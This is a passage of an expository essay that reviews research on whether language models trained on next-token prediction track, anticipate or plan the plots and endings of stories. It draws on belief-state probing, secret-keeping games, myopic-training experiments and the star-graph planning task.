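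*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) cites a 2023 benchmark of short mysteries on which GPT-4 solved fewer than 40 percent, well below human performance. A later benchmark, *WHODUNIT* (2025), used published fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the culprit in 84 percent of these stories and did only about 1 to 3 percent worse when the characters had different names. GPT-4o was evidently not just recalling a name that goes with a title. But a model trained on many discussions of a famous plot might recognize it under other names, so the swap doesn't rule out memory altogether. Both models are now old, and a correct answer at the end would not show that a model had identified a suspect earlier in the story.

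A novelist who has already chosen the murderer makes many small decisions to fit that choice, such as who has an alibi and whose past the narrator passes over quickly. A model that gives the right suspect a higher probability can therefore predict each of these details slightly better, even in chapter three, before the detective has named anyone.

### Story trajectories and the goals of writers

William Benzon, who criticized Fletcher's argument from hardware, argued in early 2023 that something like this happens in ChatGPT. In his view, "predicting the next word" describes how the model was trained, not what the trained network does when it tells a story. The stories he got from ChatGPT tended to have five parts: an initial situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He proposed that this whole trajectory is in place when the model begins a story, and that both the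 trajectory and the words already written influence each new word. He compared the model to a jazz soloist who knows how many choruses are left but not which notes are coming. Benzon did not claim to know how the trajectory worked inside the network, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

The five parts alone can't show whether a model represents the structure of the whole story, and neither could the well-formed tales from Grimes's program. If a person wrote the first two parts, ChatGPT would probably supply the other three, although it could not have planned the first two. It would only have to recognize which part it was in and know which part usually follows. Even that is more than local succession in the narrow sense, because recognizing the current part can depend on text from many paragraphs back.

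*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats the writer as the hidden cause of a text. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write sentences that serve it. A model has access only to the sentences, but because one intention affects many of them, a model that infers it from the early sentences can predict the later ones better. If a text begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, good prediction requires information about what else a person who believes this is likely to say.

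Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A probe of the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, 89 percent of what it generated was consistent with that type's beliefs. The loss had no term for authors either, but the network learned to represent them, and this representation affected its output.

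In 2017, researchers at OpenAI got a similar result for real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive. Setting this unit to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Sutskever cites this experiment as one reason he came to trust next-token training. Following the emotions of a story is harder, because they keep changing.

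A story's ending is harder to infer than a writer's opinion, because a novelist who plans to kill the hero in the last chapter may conceal that until then. The authors in the encyclopedia reveal their beliefs with almost every statement, and a disappointed customer usually sounds disappointed from the first line. Andreas also points out that when a model writes its own text, there is no author's intention to infer at the start. Information about the supposed author enters only as the model samples each token.

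### How far dependence reaches in real text

These arguments matter only if distant parts of a text help to predict what comes next. Physicists have measured this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) calculated the mutual information between pairs of characters at various distances. They proved that in any Markov process, mutual information cannot fall as slowly as a power of the distance. It normally falls exponentially, and the same is true when an unseen Markov process with a fixed number of states generates the text. In the Markov example they plot, it falls about 22,000-fold over another 60 characters. In English and French text, it fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the distance.

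Lin and Tegmark's explanation is hierarchy. In their toy grammar, one symbol expands into several, each of those into several more, and so on. Two symbols d places apart in the finished text have a common ancestor only about log d generations back, so if dependence shrinks by a constant factor per generation, it shrinks as a power of d. One could describe a story the same way, as an outline that expands into scenes, which expand into sentences.

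But their measurements provide little evidence about stories. They acknowledge that most of the long-range information seems to come from poems in the French sample and from markup code in the English Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result but doubted that the power law holds for ordinary prose.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, object to measuring the information between pairs of tokens. In a text that repeats one token forever, any two tokens carry full information about each other at every distance, yet the last token alone is as useful for predicting the rest as the entire first half. They therefore measured how much information the first half of a text carries about the second, by comparing how well Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, predicted the second half with and without the first.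 This difference is the amount by which reading the first half lowers the loss, so it directly measures how much training rewards the use of earlier text. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, it grew as a power of the text's length, L^β, over thousands of tokens.

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, so as a text gets longer, the total information shared between its halves grows while the amount per token shrinks. If β were 0.5, the halves of a text four times as long would share twice as much information in total, but half as much per token. Chen and colleagues also prove that a model can capture all of this information only if its memory of the text grows at least as fast as the information does. A transformer's key-value cache meets this condition.

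Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also found that distant text improves prediction, but only slightly. They measured how the loss of four open models on real texts depended on the amount of preceding text. The loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, on web pages, but it levelled off on poetry. About half of the decline in the models' uncertainty came from a growing number of tokens that the earlier text made almost certain, and the other half came from slightly better predictions of the remaining tokens. One of the models, which they trained themselves, soon came close to its final performance with short contexts but took much longer to learn to use long ones.

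None of this shows that the distant information concerns the plot. The first half of a novel also reveals the characters' names, the setting and the author's favorite words. Scheibner and colleagues mention that the whole text may share a hidden variable, which a reader estimates more and more precisely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a theory in which most of the slow gain comes from remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. A model could make both kinds of gain without representing how the story ends.

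### The omens

A small example shows why even a variable that governs a whole story might improve prediction so little. Suppose that every story in a collection ends in reconciliation or in ruin, each with probability 0.5, and that every scene contains one omen. The omen is good with probability 0.6 if the story will end well and 0.4 if it will not. A model has read four scenes, whose omens were good, bad, good and good. The probability of these omens is

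0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.0864 if the story ends in reconciliation,

0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.0384 if it ends in ruin.

The two endings were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of reconciliation is now 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.0384), or 0.692. The next omen will be good with probability 0.692 × 0.6 + 0.308 × 0.4, or 0.538.

Another model sees only the last scene, in which the omen was good. For this model, the probability of reconciliation is 0.6, and the probability of another good omen is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If the true probability of an event is p and a model gives it q, the model's average extra loss is p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is what the first model saves by using all four scenes:

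| Prediction | All four scenes | Last scene only | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next omen is good | 0.538 | 0.52 | 0.001 bits |
| The story ends in reconciliation | 0.692 | 0.6 | 0.026 bits |

The saving on the ending is over 25 times larger, but a story has only one ending. In a story of a hundred scenes, using the whole would save an average of about 1.9 bits on all the omens together and 0.9 on the ending. If each scene had a thousand tokens and the loss were two bits per token, the total loss would be about 200,000 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for estimating the global variable, but the reward is tiny or absent at most tokens. This fits the slow learning Scheibner and colleagues observed.

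To make the best predictions, the model needs only the number of good omens so far minus the number of bad ones. Each extra good omen multiplies the odds of reconciliation by 1.5, so a difference of two gives odds of 2.25 to 1. This difference both summarizes the story so far and forecasts its ending, so in this example tracking the story is the same as anticipating its ending.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

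The number in the omen example is a simple belief state, meaning a probability for each possible value of something hidden, revised as the evidence comes in. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, investigated whether next-token training produces such states. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states according to fixed probabilities and emit a token at each step. If η is the list of probabilities for the states, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other one, then an ideal observer who sees x updates η to

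η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states. The ideal observer's possible beliefs about these states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then used linear regression to look for these beliefs in its activations. They found the fractal on a plane within the 64-dimensional activation space, and it had emerged gradually during training.

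Another of their processes bears more directly on stories. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two were the same. The first bit doesn't help a model predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. Similarly, the father's order about the clock makes no difference to the herring but matters a great deal to the last sentence. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the model's internal representations of different situations. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for these much better (R² = 0.95) than differences in next-token predictions did (R² = 0.31). So the transformer distinguished between situations that had the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens.

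The hidden process in these experiments had only a handful of states and generated all of the data. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained on ordinary text. Of 13 candidate groups of features, 5 passed a test of whether the features' combined position predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The five groups appear to represent things like a word's grammatical role and whether the text is in the first or third person, and none seems to represent plot.

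In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote 400,000 short passages while a program nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program moved to a neighboring one about every 20 tokens. The passages read more or less like ordinary text, and each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the current direction. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the passages. A linear readout of its activations picked the right direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

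Next-token training can therefore teach a transformer to track a hidden variable from faint evidence mixed in with everything else in a text. The omens are even fainter evidence. Each carries 0.029 bits of information about the ending, less than half of what one token revealed in Jerpelea's experiment, and each scene has only one omen. Jerpelea's passages were also only 256 tokens long, so the transformer never had to track the variable over the length of a story.

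## The view that models represent many possible stories and commit to none

A belief state gives each possible ending a probability without picking one. Someone reading a novel is uncertain about an ending the author has already chosen, but when a language model writes the story itself, there may not be a chosen ending. On a third view, a model can learn a great deal about how stories of a certain kind develop, and use this in every sentence, without having chosen how the current one will develop.

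### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave this view its best-known form in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a role, more like a performer in improvisational theatre than an actor who has studied a script. At any point, many characters would fit the conversation so far, and the model's next-token probabilities reflect all of them. They call this a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over characters. Each new stretch of text rules out some of these characters.

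They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot in the first role gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without first choosing an object, and each answer shrinks the set of objects that still fit. To check this, they propose asking the chatbot to reveal the object, then having it generate that reply again. Sometimes it will name a different object that also fits all the answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents the game as a teaching tool, compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", where the object emerges from the questions.

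Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish the simulator (the model plus the sampling of tokens) from the characters it produces. They took the distinction from a 2022 online essay that compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern how every object moves but have no goals. Likewise, a villain in a generated story may want to rule the world while the model gives a high probability to his downfall, because ambitious villains in stories usually fall.

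This account doesn't require the model to contain a list of candidate objects or endings, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether it does. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* comes closer to a claim about activations. It proposes that each moment of a story corresponds to a belief state in the model, and the whole story to a path through such states. But its experiments, on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, measured the emotions in the story so far, not the probabilities of its endings.

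### One unfinished story, continued many times

In the omens example, a model that had read three good omens and one bad one gave reconciliation a probability of 0.692. If it continues that text a hundred times, about 69 of the stories should end in reconciliation and 31 in ruin. If it had already committed to an ending, all hundred would end the same way, apart from errors.

No step in the first procedure chooses an ending. The model writes a good omen next with probability 0.538, which raises the probability of reconciliation to 0.771, or a bad one, which lowers it to 0.6. The average of these, weighted by how often each happens, is the probability it started with:

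0.538 × 0.771 + 0.462 × 0.6 = 0.692

The ending becomes settled only as the model samples more omens. An author could instead toss a coin for the ending before writing, then plant omens to match. Over many stories, this author would produce any given sequence of omens and ending as often as the model does, so researchers can't tell from finished stories which method produced them. They have to stop a story halfway and continue it repeatedly from the same text. Starting from the beginning each time wouldn't distinguish the two methods, because even a model that commits early might write different first sentences and commit to different endings.

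Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the text has to be the same. A model's state, including its key-value cache, depends only on its parameters and the tokens it has processed. Two novelists with identical first chapters may intend different endings, but two runs of one model on identical text cannot differ in this way. The model may still have a default ending that it reaches every time from that text. So if the continuations end differently, the ending was still open. If they all end the same way, the model may have represented that ending in advance, or the story may have left no other plausible one.

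A spread of endings doesn't by itself favor this view over the view that models learn only what tends to come next, because Shannon's word-by-word method would also produce a spread. Researchers could tell the two views apart by having a model continue both versions of the clock story many times, one in which the father stops the clock and one in which he winds it. The frequencies of the endings should differ between the versions only if the model's distribution over endings depends on the opening.

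### Tokens that change the outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly continued a text to find the points where its outcome becomes settled. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a prompt. At each token, they took every alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model identified the outcome of every continuation. They then weighted the outcomes by the token probabilities to get the odds of each outcome at every point in the text. Analyzing a single response took about a million tokens.

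When GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens of one response. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress, and after that almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer. Other such shifts occurred at tokens as ordinary as an opening parenthesis.

For stories, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 an opening sentence and two possible last sentences, and required it to finish with one of them. A statistical test found an abrupt change in the odds in only 7 percent of 30 stories, compared with 63 percent of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names. When the test found no such change, in stories or other tasks, the model had mostly favored one outcome throughout. This suggests early commitment, but the model might simply have preferred the more sensible ending,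 since the story dataset pairs a sensible ending with a wrong one.

The abrupt changes concern only the response that GPT-3.5 actually wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that the model would finish a response without sampling an alternative token that greatly changed the odds of each ending. With two endings, a change counted as large if it shifted the probabilities by about 42 percentage points or more. For stories, the probability of finishing without such a change averaged 0.27. The ending was often stable if the model kept to its most likely wording, but a slightly less likely word could easily change it.

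Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who accidentally says "Billy woke up in a hole" instead of "hotel" would correct the slip, while a model might carry on with a story about a hole. They take this as a sign that people usually plan what they will say and that models may form the story as they go. That reading is reasonable, but the experiment examined only outputs, and a model that represented an ending could produce the same output by switching to another ending as soon as an unexpected word appeared. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and very short stories with the endings supplied.

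A model can also settle on an outcome before stating it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point at which a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, which can happen while it is still writing out its reasoning. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the reasoning written so far differs from one run to the next. "Commits to none" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every moment in a story. Many endings may be open early in the text and only one may remain later, perhaps well before a reader could name it.

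### Secrets that appear nowhere in the text

Other experiments ask a model to choose something without revealing it. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a conversation in which the assistant had already claimed to be thinking of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was a particular number, 200 times for each of the ten, always from the same point in the conversation. If a player has chosen a number and answers honestly, the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, including GPT-4.1, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no", whichever number was asked about.

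However, a sum of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number. With ten numbers, a model that hadn't chosen one would also score 1 if it said "yes" to each a tenth of the time. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its score near 1 was probably luck.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When they named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158. Most of these contradictions therefore can't have occurred because the model hadn't chosen an object, so the game is weaker evidence for the superposition account than it first appears.

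Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice through a game. After each question, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which of ten options it had selected. When the options were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed at 43 percent of turns and at least once in every game. Versions of the models that reasoned before answering were not consistently better. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

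Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no goal to drift, because the model may form a preference only while processing the question. To test this, Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run therefore had the same transcript, and the answers to a later question were spread over the ten options. Repeated questions produced the kind of drift that Luo and colleagues had reported. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the drift almost vanished.

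Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, found the same with a game in which one player picks a word and the other guesses its letters. If the visible pattern is "_ a _ e", the word could be "lake" or "game". If the player then guesses K, the correct reply is yes for "lake" and no for "game". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probabilities for its reply in either case, so it can't be right in both. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret behind the same conversation, so it doesn't rule out a model that always picks "lake" when a game begins this way.

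In practice the models had no such reliable default. After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues split each game into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked it to confirm or deny five words that fit the pattern, including the one it had revealed. To pass, it had to confirm that word and reject the rest. They ran 50 games under each condition:

| Model | Public conversation only | Private reasoning kept | Short private notes |
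|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens. Baldelli and colleagues also documented the failure in the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). Private text isn't always enough, though. When Qwen3 32B had to play a patient with an undisclosed illness, it passed only 16 percent of the time even when its reasoning was kept, and it tended to reveal the illness.

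These games require more than a story does, because the host in Hangman must choose a word at the start, while a story can be consistent even if its ending stays open until the last page. The results show that models don't reliably make an arbitrary choice and keep it without writing it down. They don't show whether a model represents several likely endings at once, as it may hold several candidate rhymes before writing a line of verse.

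### Novelists and private drafts

Many human novelists also begin without a fixed ending, perhaps with only a character or a situation, and discover the outcome as they write. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people who invent a story one sentence at a time may fork much as models do. So not having chosen an ending on page one doesn't distinguish a model from a writer. But a novelist can make a decision on page 100, leave it out of the manuscript, and write the next 200 pages to fit it. A model without private text can do something similar only if the first hundred pages lead it to that decision.

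A model that can write private text can choose an ending before it starts the visible story, as a novelist does. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions could record its chosen object in a monologue hidden from the user. Models that reason before they answer can plan a story in the same way, and a model can also commit to a plot in an outline that the reader sees. If one run samples "the father is dead" in its private draft and another samples "the father comes home", the two stories can open with the same sentence but lead to different endings.

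A choice written in this way can affect a whole story. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in a model's prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story of about 450 words. The word never appeared in the stories. But when a model was shown two of them and asked which was written with a given secret word, it chose correctly 78 percent of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50 percent by chance. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For stories by GPT-5.4, the figure was 42 percent, significantly below chance, so the secret seems to have affected those stories too.

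A model can follow a secret theme more easily than a secret ending. Once the old man is on the staircase, the lens and the light follow from the setting, and the model may no longer need the word in the prompt. But an ending such as the father's death might have to affect scenes where nothing yet points to it. The draft also has to stay available to the model until the story is finished. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so a model that writes a novel one chapter per turn may lose its chosen ending after the first chapter.

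## Does next-token training reward looking ahead?

The models that failed at Hangman could not keep a secret word without writing it down, and nothing in next-token training obviously teaches them to. Although the loss scores each token separately, training also rewards a model for preparing for words beyond the next one, because errors at later tokens change how it processes earlier ones. But this reward is limited in ways that matter for stories.

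### How a later token trains an earlier computation

When a model predicts the word "clock" in the last sentence of the clock story, it can use the keys and values it stored for the father's order. If these had made the order easier to find, the model could have given "clock" a higher probability. To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The program works backward through every calculation that contributed to the prediction, including those at the first sentence. An error in the last sentence therefore changes how the model will process sentences like the first.

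Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum. Suppose the model had a separate copy θᵢ of its parameters at each position i (in reality all the copies are identical), and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at position i to improve the prediction made there, while those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions.

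Wu and colleagues use this to separate two reasons why activations might contain information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a token because it will help with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the next one. In what they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help later as well. For example, the information that the clock has stopped might help a model predict the rest of the first sentence, and it would still be available at the end of the story. Only pre-caching depends on the terms with j > i.

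A feature that doesn't help predict the next token can also arise because parameters are shared across positions, without being preparation for later tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so what training builds for one position also operates at others, where it may be useless. They examined a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that made no difference to the next move, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. For the irrelevant squares, the training signal from the next move was indistinguishable from zero, while the signals from later moves and from the shared parameters were both positive.

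### Training without the later signal

To measure how much pre-caching helps, Wu and colleagues compared the loss of a normal model with that of a "myopic" one, trained without the terms where j > i. The myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but errors at later tokens can't change how it learns to process earlier ones.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. At each step the model receives a number x and usually only has to return it. With probability p, it instead has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each step and store it. With p = 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that no later step will need a given sine. The normal model learned to compute it anyway, so a transformer can learn to prepare for something that will probably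 not happen. The normal model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

On ordinary text the benefit was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

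Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94 percent of that improvement. In another test, a new model received the normal model's stored activations and could use each step entirely to predict the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so the normal model was giving up very little next-token accuracy to help later predictions. On this evidence, most of what a small model passes forward is information it computed to predict the next token that also helps with later ones.

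The result may not hold for large models. When Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, open models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. Current models are far larger, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) finds that simple forms of planning also increase with size. The passages in both of Wu and colleagues' experiments were also only a few sentences long, too short to contain a setup and its distant payoff.

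Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with tiny transformers trained on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the normal ones 2.53, so the myopic models gave the true token, on average (a geometric mean), less than half the probability that the normal ones did. This gap is about six times as large as the one for GPT-2, which may be partly due to the method. Rofin and colleagues also stopped later errors from adjusting the weights that turn an earlier token's vector into keys and values, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. This handicaps the myopic models further.

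The myopic models still learned grammar. Probes read parts of speech and grammatical relations from them about as well as from the normal models. Rofin and colleagues also looked for information about how far into the original story an excerpt's tokens came. In the normal models, errors at later tokens began to contribute to this feature partway through training. A model with this information can tell an opening from an ending, which is a rudimentary kind of global structure. But a model could recognize these from stock phrases, so the feature needn't involve the plot.

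Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains why researchers can sometimes predict a model's next few words from its current activations. They deleted features one at a time in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features with unusually large effects on later tokens often concerned computer code and other formal structure. But the features that best predicted words up to five tokens ahead tended to be those that mattered for the next token. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. I agree for the next few words, but five tokens is much shorter than a story.

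### The star graph

These experiments test what a model prepares while reading a given text. Writing a story also requires choices whose consequences come much later. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task with one such choice, and next-token training failed on it completely.

The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example has three arms:

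3→61, 5→29, 12→40, 5→77, 16→90, 40→8, 77→3, 5→12, 29→16. Start: 5. Goal: 61.

The answer is 5, 77, 3, 61. Only the first step is difficult, because three connections lead out of 5 and nothing about 77 shows that it is the right choice. Working backwards from 61 is easy, because the only connection into 61 comes from 3, the only one into 3 comes from 77, and the only one into 77 comes from 5.

Under teacher forcing, though, the model is given 77 before it has to predict 3, so it can find 3 by looking up the connection that begins with 77. It can find 61 the same way, from the connection that begins with 3. This lookup takes no planning, and the model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

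The cheat also removes evidence the model might have used to learn to work backwards. Once the lookup predicts the later nodes perfectly, their loss is near zero and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the first step can then provide a useful training signal for the backward method. A model that traces the path correctly for all but one step ends up at an arbitrary node and chooses an arm no better than by chance, so a partial solution doesn't reduce the loss. If each of l steps could be any of C operations, training may have to search through about C^l combinations, or 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. More training data doesn't help, because the cheat works on every example.

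Bachmann and Nagarajan used up to 200,000 graphs to train a small transformer from scratch, fine-tune a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and train Mamba, a recurrent model. The models eventually reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as picking an arm at random. To test whether the cheat was responsible, the researchers wrote a random first step into the answer and let the models continue. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

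The models, even those trained from scratch, succeeded when the answer ran backwards from the goal to the start, since every step was then a lookup. In another variant, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with meaningless placeholders, so the model had to produce every node from the graph alone. Most models couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples, including the first step. They became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that they had learned to work backwards from the goal. The same architectures could therefore represent a solution that they hadn't learned under ordinary teacher forcing.

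Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they list ways around the problem. One is to have the model write the intermediate steps before the answer. Once it has written out the path from the goal, it only needs to reverse that path. Models that reason in text before they answer can do this, just as they can choose a story's ending in a private draft.

### How far a story resembles the graph

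Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories pose the same problem. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob turns on Alex but fails to stop him, and Alex defeats Bob. In his last words, Bob reveals that he was a double agent. He had obeyed the king's order to keep the king's trust, failed on purpose, and now passes on the secrets that allow Alex to win. An author has to think of the double agent before writing the betrayal. But when a model in training has to predict the explanation, the text it is given already includes the betrayal and most of the confession, so simple inference is enough. When it has to predict the betrayal, nothing earlier in the story prepares for it, so the betrayal looks arbitrary. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect a model trained this way to write twists at random and then contrive resolutions for them.

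They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The comparison does fit the clock story in one respect, since the father's order makes the last sentence easy to connect to the first, but nothing before the order makes it predictable.

In other respects, stories should be easier to learn from. Only one first step is correct in the graph task because the goal is given. A story's ending is seldom given in advance, so no single opening is correct, and a model only has to estimate how likely each one is. It can learn from many examples how often friends betray each other in adventure stories, and that the betrayal often fails, without deducing either from the ending. A model also gains nothing from half solving the graph, whereas in the example of the omens even a weak guess about the ending slightly improved the prediction of the next omen. And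 because no model predicts prose perfectly, the later parts of a story keep contributing to the gradient.

The resemblance is closest when someone asks for a story with a particular ending. If the prompt says that Bob must turn out to have been loyal all along, it gives the goal from the start, and the model has to choose an apparent betrayal that leads to that ending.

Another limitation of teacher forcing, which applies to all stories, is that the text is fixed during training. A prediction error in the resolution can change how the model processes the betrayal, but it can't reward the model for choosing a better betrayal, because a human author already chose it. Next-token training therefore directly rewards tracking a story and anticipating what comes next. It rewards shaping a story only indirectly, to the extent that the model has to imitate stories that authors shaped.

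### Objectives that ask for more of the future

One response is to make the model predict several tokens at once. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model k output heads, each of which predicts a different one of the next k tokens. At each position t, the loss is

−[log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

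All the heads use the same activations, so the activations have to contain information about all k tokens. The second head has to predict a token without seeing the one just before it. On the star graph, it would have to predict 3 without seeing 77, so the lookup would no longer work.

The gains on ordinary language were modest. Gloeckle and colleagues tested models on Multi-News, a collection of news articles with summaries. They scored the models' summaries with ROUGE-2, which is based on how many pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference. In two comparisons, next-token models scored 16.88 and 17.56. Models trained to predict two tokens scored 0.44 and 0.42 higher, and models trained to predict four scored 0.70 and 0.40 higher. On multiple-choice tests of 7-billion-parameter models, training to predict two tokens made no difference, and training to predict four slightly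 lowered the average score.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for the effect in the models' activations. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes for a prompt contained about the codes for the text that followed. Multi-token training only modestly reduced the models' focus on the nearest tokens, and the task had a larger effect. The activations contained information about more distant tokens when the task required it, and mostly about the next token when the task required only local syntax. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token models already contain a lot of information about later tokens, and that small additions are enough to use it. This may be one reason changing the objective has had limited effects.

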